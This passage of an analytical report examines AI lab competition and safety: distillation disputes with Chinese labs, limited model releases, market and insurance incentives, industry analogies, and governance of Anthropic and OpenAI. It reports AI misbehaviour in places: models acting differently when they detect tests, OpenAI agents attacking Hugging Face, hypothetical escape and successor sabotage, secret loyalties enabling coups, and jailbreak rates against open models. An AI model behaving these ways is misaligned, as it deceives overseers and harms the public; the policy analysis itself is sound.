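| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

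Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in a joint advisory (2026). They said six Chinese firms have extracted capabilities from American models since at least late 2024, making their own development much faster and cheaper. The agencies consider distillation the core of these firms' strategy and "not merely a supplement". Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

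China's foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations unfounded, while DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to a state newspaper article by Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Alibaba had not answered an earlier accusation in June either. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called that accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder", as quoted in Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

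In July, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that the company's Kimi K3 model was a distilled copy and credited its improvement to a new architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, criticised K3 for other reasons but accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. Other researchers said there was no evidence for the American claims about K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

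Both sides could be partly right, since a lab can copy a lot and still invent things of its own. The exchange counts measure how much data the Chinese labs collected, not how much that data improved their models. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in blaming copying for cheap competition, and Moonshot has an interest in denying that it copied.

Anthropic's new safeguards may soon provide a better test of how much Chinese labs rely on distillation. In October, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic said early results showed that the safeguards reduced the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. If distillation is the core of the Chinese labs' strategy and other American labs achieve similar reductions, the open-weight gap of about three months should widen during 2027. Models released in late 2026 probably came too soon to show much effect, since their developers could have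 collected the data before October.

How much a lab risks by pausing depends on how much its followers rely on copying. A follower that only copies can catch up with the leader during a pause but can't pass it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made roughly this claim about Chinese labs in September, saying they can "never get ahead of us". But a follower that also does good research of its own can use distillation to catch up and then pass the leader.

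### What a few months of withholding are worth

Keeping a model private protects it from distillation. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public. A limited release can therefore help a lab keep its lead, which partly makes up for the revenue it loses by restricting access.

But Anthropic could not keep the capability itself rare for long. On 14 August, between four and five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. In Z.ai's own tests, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 at finding known security flaws and came close to it at exploiting them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic had forecast in June that rivals would take 6 to 12 months to catch up, but Z.ai did so in less than three.

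It is unclear how much GLM-5.3 owes to copying. Axios reports that Z.ai let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments, which would have improved its skills without help from Claude. However, Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Z.ai in the weeks before the launch. Anthropic's experiments suggest that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. If so, a lab that withholds its most dangerous model can still shorten its lead by selling access to its other models.

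The original's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's protections between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on protected Claude models. An attacker who could not get help from Mythos Preview in April could get it from GLM-5.3 by September, so Anthropic's restraint protected the public only during the months in between.

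Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, reports that the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in April than in all of 2025, and almost 20 times their monthly average for that year. These figures come from Anthropic, which built the model. A flaw that has been found can still be exploited until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix.

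To illustrate what a head start can do, suppose critical software contains 10,000 flaws that a new model could exploit, and defenders can fix 1,000 a month. Exposure is the number of unfixed flaws multiplied by the months that attackers have to exploit them.

| Defenders' head start | Flaws left when attackers get the capability | Total exposure (flaw-months) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 50,000 | – |
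| Two weeks | 9,500 | about 45,000 | 10% |
| Two months | 8,000 | 32,000 | 36% |
| Five months | 5,000 | 12,500 | 75% |
| Ten months | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Five months is only half the time defenders need, but it removes three quarters of the exposure because attackers find fewer flaws and have less time to use each one. A few months can therefore help a lot even if a rival is certain to catch up. They would help much less against a danger that nobody can patch quickly, such as a model that helps people design a pathogen. The example also overstates the benefit of short delays because it treats every flaw as equally serious and assumes that every user installs the fixes.

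Sceptics doubt that withholding Mythos Preview achieved even this much. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. If a similar model was already on sale, attackers may not have needed to wait for GLM-5.3. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI could watch how people used it and cut off those who misused it, which nobody can do once a model's weights are public.

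Followers' speed thus affects both how much a lab loses by withholding a model and how much the public gains. If the next lab is two weeks behind, the leader gives up two weeks of sales and the public gets very little protection. Anthropic argues in *2028* that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese labs by tightening controls on chips and stopping distillation. In the example, a lead that long would let defenders fix everything. It would also protect Anthropic from its cheapest competitors, so the company is not a neutral judge of the policy.

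### Whether followers take less care

Much of the evidence on followers' safety work concerns Chinese labs. In its paper *2028*, Anthropic reports that only 3 of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed testing whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In US government tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

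CAISI, the government centre that ran those tests, found more mixed results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. The model would help build software attacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But it seemed harder to trick or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. It first gave the model only to selected security partners and released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. The plan resembles a much shorter version of what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so leaders' safety practices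 may spread along with their capabilities. In the example above, a two-week delay would reduce exposure by only a tenth.

Safety ratings that include American followers help separate the effect of a lab's market position from that of its nationality. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba got grades in the D range. xAI and Meta are American, and xAI mostly sells closed models, so neither nationality nor open weights can explain the whole pattern. Leaders and followers differ less in whether they publish safety policies. METR's list of companies with published frontier safety policies that month included followers such as Cohere and Naver, but no Chinese company.

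None of this measures spending, since a lab may run tests without publishing them and graders can credit only what they can see. The gap in safeguards is better established, because outsiders have tested the models directly. Such a gap is also what one would expect given the followers' incentives. Many of them compete on price, and GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as the leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Developers of open-weight models have even less reason to pay for strong safeguards, since anyone who downloads the model can remove them. But the three top-rated labs employed many people who worried about AI risk before they had a lead, so the lead may not have made them careful.

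### The case for open release

Supporters of open models think the benefits to defenders and researchers are worth some loss of control. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 gives companies a cheaper way to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and that Z.ai released a service that uses it to scan code. Only organisations that Anthropic selected could use Mythos Preview this way, and they were unlikely to include a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

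Outsiders can also check open models more easily. Within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, Axios reported tests of it by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep. But two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Epoch AI was still piecing together public evidence on whether the model was as dangerous as the company had said. Restricting a model makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether the restriction was justified.

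Downloaded weights also let researchers do things they cannot do through a company's website, such as examine a model's internal workings or retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive. People outside the few labs that can build frontier models can therefore do more safety research, and those labs can use much of it for free.

Open weights also reduce frontier labs' returns, which was Ball's complaint about K3. Like other reductions in the prize, this should make labs hurry less, but it also leaves the leader with less to lose and less money to spend on safety.

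The strongest objection is that a developer can't take back an open release. If GLM-5.3 turns out to be more dangerous than Z.ai believed, nobody can withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. Waiting a year before release would avoid some of this danger by giving defenders time to prepare for what the model can do. It would hinder research fairly little, since scientists can learn a lot from a year-old model, though it would hinder research more on abilities that only the newest models have. A developer that waited would also probably lose most of its users to one that didn't.

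## When competition itself makes products safer

Customers who would leave a lab for delaying its models might also leave it for being careless. If an AI agent deletes a company's records, the company can take its business to another lab. Researchers who distrust their employer's precautions can work for a rival, and an insurer can raise its price or refuse to renew a policy. A monopolist faces less of this pressure because its customers and staff have nowhere comparable to go.

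Suppose a lab could pay $300 million to prevent a failure that otherwise has a 20% chance of happening. If the lab has close rivals, the failure would drive away customers worth $2 billion in profit. That is an expected loss of $400 million, so the lab pays for the fix. A monopolist would lose only the customers who gave up on AI altogether. If they are worth $200 million, its expected loss is $40 million, so it doesn't pay for the fix.

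But customers can discipline a lab only for failures they notice. If they hear about only half of them, the expected loss falls to $200 million, and even the lab with rivals skips the fix. Customers must also bear the harm themselves, or at least care about it, since a failure that hurts only strangers may drive nobody away. Finally, customers must find out soon enough. If they find out after five years and the lab discounts future profits at 20% a year, the $400 million loss is worth only $161 million today.

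### Why firms that use AI pay for safety and their supplier may not

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to its AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots answer questions about bookings. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancellations, which can lead to fines or harm the agency's reputation. The developer bears none of these losses directly.

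The developer first chooses how much safety training to do, and then negotiates an access fee with each agency separately. Each agency can add safety training of its own before the agencies compete for customers. For every unit an agency sells, avoidable accidents cost it

b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the amount of safety data the developer uses and k is the amount the agency adds. b is the size of the accident problem, and β is how quickly more data reduces it. ρ is less than 1 because the developer's data fit each agency's work less well than the agency's own. If ρ is 0.5, for example, 10,000 of the developer's examples do as much for an agency as 100 of its own, but they help every agency at once.

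In this model, competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking business from the others. With five agencies offering similar services (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that if one agency's safety improvement adds $1 to industry profit before training costs, that agency gains $3.67 and the other four lose a total of $2.67. If β is 1, each agency raises its safety training to 1.9 times the level that would maximise industry profit. The public may welcome the extra training, since industry profit does not include uncompensated harm to consumers.

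However, more competitors do not always make each firm safer. When a market has more agencies, each one sells less and so gains less from making every sale safer. With the same numbers, going from two agencies to five reduces the training an agency would choose by about 20%, and going to ten reduces it by 38%. The developer can make up the difference with its own training if it has enough customers, because its return on that training grows with the number of firms that benefit.

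The developer gains from safety only by charging more for a safer model. Suppose some extra training costs it $10 million and is worth $3 million to each of the five agencies, so the industry would gain a net $5 million. The developer negotiates fees after it has paid for the training, so the agencies have no reason to reimburse it. If both sides have equal bargaining power, the developer gets half of the $15 million benefit, or $7.5 million, which is less than the training cost. It therefore skips the training, although the agencies would be better off if they could agree to pay for it jointly.

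This problem is worse when the developer charges by use than when it charges a flat subscription. A fee for each token (a fragment of text that models process) raises an agency's cost per sale, so the agency loses business to its rivals and gives up more than the developer receives. In the five-agency example, the developer's share of the benefit falls from 50% to 35%. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based sales. However, agencies that compete fiercely on safety will pay a lot for it, which can push the developer's safety spending above the level that maximizes industry profit.

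Tsoy also considers several developers competing to supply the same firms. Their competition lowers access fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. A customer with a better alternative can bargain the fee down by the same amount however safe the model is, so the developer still gains as much from making it a little safer. In the banking model, by contrast, lower future profits make a gamble more attractive. Tsoy's result depends on assuming that switching developers is difficult, because otherwise price competition would drive them out of business.

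Making the developer share the agencies' existing liability for accidents would not change safety investment either, because the developer would recover its share through higher fees. Adding new liability would raise investment if training could prevent most of the accidents. All these results concern errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophes.

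### Ordinary accidents and catastrophes

Insurers have to distinguish routine errors from disasters because they price the two very differently. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) sorts AI accidents by size and by who suffers from them. The examples in the table are Trout's.

| | Customers suffer | Other people suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's faulty advice | A model reproduces somebody's copyrighted work |
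| Rare, with damage above $100 million | An AI coding agent puts a bug into a major technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone stops it |

Market pressure is best at preventing small accidents that hurt customers, because these happen often enough for customers to learn which products to avoid. Even for these accidents, Trout's review of economic research finds that competition has mixed effects. Firms with similar products may take more care than is efficient to win each other's customers. But a good reputation becomes a weaker incentive to take care as the number of firms grows, and firms take less care when buyers cannot see how safe a product is.

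Customers can do little about a model that escapes during testing, since they may not know it exists. The lab's main financial reason to prevent such an escape is liability, and a lab cannot pay out more than it owns. For example, a lab worth $100 billion might have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. Its owners' expected loss is only $100 million a year, but an insurer that covered all the damage would have to charge at least $1 billion. A precaution that halved the risk for $300 million a year would reduce uninsured owners' expected loss by $50 million a year, but would save an insured lab $500 million a year in premiums. The lab would therefore take the precaution only if it were insured and the insurer could check that it had done so.

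A lab has no reason to buy this insurance voluntarily, because it would be paying for damage that it could otherwise leave to the victims. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a stake in the question, proposes that governments require insurance for catastrophic risks only.

Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer to discipline the main labs, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Critics of regulation by insurance point out that competing insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to gain market share. An insurer that covered every lab would have no stake in which one won the race, and it could fund safety research that benefited them all. Similarly, American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash.

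Full cover is probably unrealistic, given Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophe might be too big to insure. The premium on a smaller policy would reflect only part of the possible damage, but the insurer could still demand precautions that the lab would not take on its own.

### The race to the top

Competition can also spread good practices. In Amodei's "Race to the Top", labs copy practices that help a rival recruit, and customers and the press sometimes encourage this too. Other labs can adopt Anthropic's published safety methods, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it needs no central coordination.

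Recruits may judge a lab's safety better than customers can, since many of them know people who work there. Recruits would have much less power over a monopolist, because a researcher who wanted to work on frontier models would have no other employer. But when staff leave a lab over safety, they may start another competitor, as Anthropic's founders did.

The main evidence for the recruiting effect is Amodei's own account of the messages that recruits send to the companies they turned down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a safety practice whatever their real reasons, giving other labs a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

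Mowshowitz objects more strongly to the idea that Anthropic needs to lead. A leading lab also speeds up the field, so Mowshowitz sees Anthropic as running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and encouraging other labs to join both. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate. Amodei himself accepts that a company can set an example when it is behind, though less powerfully.

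To see why that concession matters, suppose a lab in first place leads others to adopt practices that cut the risk by 20%, but the extra speed raises it by 30%. Overall, the risk rises by 4%. In second place, the same lab might cut the risk by only 15% but raise it by just 5%, so the risk would fall by about 11% overall. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either effect.

Amodei replies to such doubts that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not. Neither thinks market pressure and liability are enough, and both want legislation as well.

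### Evidence from airlines, car inspections and biology

Airlines come fairly close to meeting the conditions for market discipline. Passengers and crew bear much of the harm from a crash, and crashes are hard to hide. An airline with a good safety record may be able to charge higher fares and pay less for insurance. But passengers cannot easily see how much an airline spends on maintenance.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins in the previous year. It adjusted for flight length, each airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time that affected every airline. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures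 instead of 3.42.

The main estimate was fairly imprecise, but the effect became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because some airlines had managers who were good at both profits and safety. The link was strongest among smaller airlines. Rose found no clear link among the largest, perhaps because regulators watched them more closely.

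Rose's results suggest that thin margins can make a firm less safe even when its own customers are at risk. They do not show that competition itself caused accidents, and Rose found no increase in accident risk after the government deregulated the industry in 1978.

Later research suggests a more complicated relationship between profit and safety. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's analysis of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found that airlines were safest when their financial performance was much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that an airline's results were above or below its profit goal, its chance of an accident was 7% lower. One explanation is that a firm just short of its target is the most tempted to cut safety spending to reach it.

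In car inspections, customers often want the less safe service. New York State requires emissions tests but lets private garages do them at a fixed price. The owner of a polluting car wants it to pass, while other people breathe most of the exhaust. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. With one more rival within 0.2 miles, a station passed roughly one more of every 100 cars that should have failed. Stations had a reason to be lenient, since owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year.

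Several comparisons suggest that competition for customers caused the leniency. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not pass more cars when other stations were nearby. Competition also did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. New stations, which had few regular customers and often closed within two years, responded to each extra rival about four times as strongly as established ones.

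An extra rival made almost no difference for cars from 2001 onwards, which faced a test that was harder to cheat. This suggests that customers can corrupt an inspection most easily when the test leaves room for manipulation. AI labs could cause a similar problem if they were free to choose the most lenient outside evaluator.

Scientists compete to be first rather than to please customers. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. An international database has objective measures of how well each team did this work. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's importance from what researchers knew before starting, such as its type and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared proteins near the top of this scale with those near the bottom.

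The important proteins were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Researchers finished mapping them more than two months faster, and the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Important proteins might be harder to study, so Hill and Stein also looked at government-funded groups whose mission was to map many kinds of protein rather than to publish first. In those groups, quality dropped less for important proteins. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks if they believed a project was very competitive.

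Other teams eventually repaired most of the damage by repeating the work, which typically cost $120,000 per protein. Hill and Stein put the total cost of these improvements since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

| Industry | What customers or users can see | Who bears most of the harm | Closest match in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Crashes, but not maintenance | Passengers and crew | Errors that damage a customer's own business |
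| Car inspections | Whether the car passes | People who breathe the exhaust | Customers who want fewer refusals and misuse the model |
| Protein research | Quality scores in a public database | Researchers who rely on the result | Hurried work on a new frontier model |

Competition is most likely to make AI safer where a model's errors hurt the developer's own customers. A business that uses an AI agent will usually notice that it has deleted files sooner than an airline passenger would learn about poor maintenance, so competition may work even better against this kind of failure than it does for airline safety. Misuse is more like car inspections, because the customer may want a laxer standard and the people harmed don't choose the supplier. A customer who wants help with a cyberattack, for example, considers a refusal a defect.

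The race to build the next frontier model has more in common with protein research, because labs cannot see most of their rivals' progress before a release and the most valuable projects attract the most competitors. But AI has no agreed measure of safety comparable to the protein database's scores. Mistakes are also harder to correct, since nobody can take back a dangerous model once it has escaped, whereas another team could always redo a poor protein structure.

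## Whether a dominant developer could escape outside oversight

Courts, regulators and outside evaluators have to make labs careful where competition does not. Critics of concentration argue that a dominant lab could escape their oversight. A lasting lead would bring it a great deal of money, capabilities nobody else has, and customers and governments that cannot do without its products. Those advantages would weaken every outside body that might check the lab, so its restraint would depend on the few people who control it.

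Secrecy and dependence weaken oversight more together than either does alone, because outsiders have to discover a violation and then be willing to punish it. Suppose skipping a safeguard saves a lab $1 billion, and the fine for skipping it is $20 billion. If regulators have a 50% chance of finding out and a 50% chance of then acting, the expected fine is $5 billion, so the lab keeps the safeguard. If secrecy cuts the chance of discovery to 20% and dependence cuts the chance of action to 10%, the expected fine falls to $400 million, so the lab skips the safeguard even though the law hasn't changed.

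### How a lead could weaken outside checks

A lab can use a model internally long before selling it. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this is too late to catch some of the worst risks, such as a misaligned model that sabotages the training of its successor. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

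Close rivals push a lab to sell its best models soon, and outsiders can then test them. A lab with a secure income could keep its best models private for longer and build the kind of hidden lead that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. As far as outsiders can tell, this has not yet happened on a large scale. Anthropic kept models of Mythos Preview's class from the general public for only about two months.

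Regulators also depend on labs for expertise. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, argues that Anthropic writes its own rules because it understands its technology better than any regulator does. But even Anthropic's own view is incomplete, and a regulator who relies on its account will know even less. The company told investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

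Rival models make a lab's claims easier to check. When Epoch AI examined the alarm over Mythos Preview, it could consider how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed on similar tests. If a lab says that a safety test is impractical, a regulator can ask whether a competitor already runs it. If only one lab were at the frontier, the regulator could compare that lab's models only with older or weaker ones.

Lobbying is cheap for a company of this size. At the third-quarter rate, 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue would be just under $70 million, almost as much as the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised over six months for all its work. When several labs lobby for different rules, legislators hear from well-informed people on more than one side. A lone leader would have no opponent with the same technical knowledge, although other industries and the public could still oppose it.

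A government that depends on one lab's products may also be unable to punish it. Suppose a ministry could prevent $2 billion of harm by suspending a supplier for a month, because the suspension would deter future violations. The suspension is worthwhile if switching to another lab costs $500 million, but not if there is no other lab and a month without AI would cost the ministry $5 billion. In the second case, the lab knows that the ministry would lose more than it gained by suspending it.

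### How a few people could use advanced AI to seize power

In the most extreme scenario, people at a leading lab use its systems to take over a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how this could happen once AI surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that even established democracies would be at risk.

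At present, even a dictator needs the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and civil servants have to keep the government running, and they can refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Somebody could give a system a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, and the system might keep it after an army or a ministry had bought it.
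- A few people could have exclusive access to powerful capabilities and use them to gain influence until they could stage a coup.

A lab's lead most directly affects exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues treat concentration between AI projects and concentration within the leading one as separate problems. A lab that is two years ahead but gives a thousand people access to its best model may be less dangerous than one that is six months ahead and gives access to only five.

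A lead in months can also understate the gap in capability. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a lab three months ahead is ahead by 30 months of progress at the old rate. Its rivals would still be only three months behind, so anyone hoping to exploit the gap would have to act quickly. So far, hacking, the capability most relevant to a coup, has spread fast. An open-weight Chinese model came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at hacking within five months of its announcement.

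The argument is a forecast, with no past case to test it against. AI already rivals experts at some kinds of hacking, but a coup also takes physical force and officials who comply, unless AI has replaced those officials too. Davidson and colleagues recommend that labs enforce rules against misuse, audit systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, and that governments oversee frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. These precautions would also be useful against lesser abuses. Buying from several providers is possible only if several labs stay near the frontier, so it conflicts with any policy of protecting one careful leader.

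### One Western project or several

Merging the leading labs would end the race between them, but it would also remove the leader's domestic rivals. Researchers at Forethought, the organisation that published *AI-Enabled Coups*, have debated with critics whether Western countries should have just one AGI project. They define this as only one organisation doing pretraining, so several strictly regulated labs would not count.

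Supporters of a single project argue that each extra lab is another potential source of catastrophe. They doubt that competing labs will share their best safety methods, since these can be valuable trade secrets. A single project would also have fewer copies of its model to guard, though each would be a more tempting target.

Opponents worry mainly about concentrated power. They also think one responsible lab could change how all the others behave. It might find and share a reliable way to align advanced AI, prove that ordinary training makes models seek power, or show that careful development can be commercially viable.

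Much of the disagreement is about whether one lab's success protects everyone or one lab's failure harms everyone. Suppose each lab has an independent 40% chance of learning how to control very advanced AI.

| Number of labs | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% |
| 5 | 92% | 1% |

Having five labs instead of one is far better if a single success is enough, but far worse if a single failure is enough for a catastrophe. One opponent of a merger expected a single success to matter more than a single failure for the next few years, but thought this could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. A critic estimated a 75% chance that a shared alignment method would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe, compared with 30% for evidence that models seek power and 20% for better safety practices. The critic thought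 such evidence would do little unless a government used it to stop other labs.

Both became more pessimistic about market pressure after customers kept using capable models that plainly lied to them. The opponent of a merger still thought that two projects were probably better than either one or six. Two labs would at least give regulators a second model to compare and governments a second supplier. If a government ran a single project itself, it would also have to oversee its own work.

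### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders

If outside checks fail, a lab's own rules determine who can stop it. Anthropic's share filing describes an unusual division of control among five classes of shares. The table combines details from the filing, Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), and Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

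| Who holds the shares | What they control | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders, jointly (Class F) | 50.1% of general shareholder votes, including the election of three of the seven directors | Control ends once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | The appointment and removal of four of the seven directors | No vote on general shareholder matters, but no expiry date |
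| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | Votes on certain limited matters | No vote on anything else |
| Public shareholders (Class A) | The other 49.9% of general votes | They decide the result only if most founders cannot agree |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | Almost nothing | They vote only where the law requires it |

Public shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to speed up or slow down. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation further protects its directors. Gadinis reports that a Delaware court ruled in July 2026 that directors of such corporations must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people. The ruling lets directors defend a costly delay but doesn't require one. Experts told ABC News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its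 benefit to society.

The trust could restrain the founders only indirectly, because it has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If Anthropic's executives wanted to release a model that the trustees considered too dangerous, the trust would have to persuade the directors it had appointed to intervene, or replace them. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final say over such a release.

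The founders may also be able to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that they can do so together with employees. Before the filing, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but he considers it a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Four of its five seats are currently filled, by a health-charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

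An unfilled board seat can weaken outside oversight. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust had filled only three of its four board seats in early October, so its directors did not have a majority. If they had split evenly with the other three directors, Amodei, as chief executive, could normally have broken the tie. The trust was still entitled to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

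Under an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, Stokel-Walker reports. The committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes all the company's directors. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the chief executive or a delegate normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

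OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal powers may give it little actual control. In November 2023, the board used its undisputed right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors pressured the board, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to safety concerns, but directors who tried to stop a popular chief executive from releasing a lucrative model could expect a similar revolt. In such a dispute, Anthropic's employees would have formal votes and could also threaten to leave.

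### What leverage outsiders have kept

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from July 2026, considers five possible brakes on Anthropic's next training run: the company's own scaling policy, its customers, the suppliers that finance its computing power, public shareholders and the trust. It concludes that the first four have already failed or never worked. Anthropic did delay its next run in November, but Amodei announced the delay as the company's own decision, a form of restraint that depends on the people in charge.

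The US government has put much more pressure on a lab, though not to make it more careful. After Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warns investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

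This case counts against the idea that a leading lab can ignore the state. The government could stop using Anthropic's models more easily because other labs sold similar ones. But it used its power to punish the company for keeping a safeguard. If a lab's customers and the state both want fewer limits, a more independent lab may be safer, provided its owners want to keep them.

States can also act through the courts. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). A lawsuit can force a company to disclose documents that no evaluator has seen, but it usually starts after the harm and can take years. The attorney general had more immediate leverage in 2025 because OpenAI needed to restructure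 its non-profit. If the restructuring agreement makes it difficult to sell shares, one of Fortune's sources would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask to change it.

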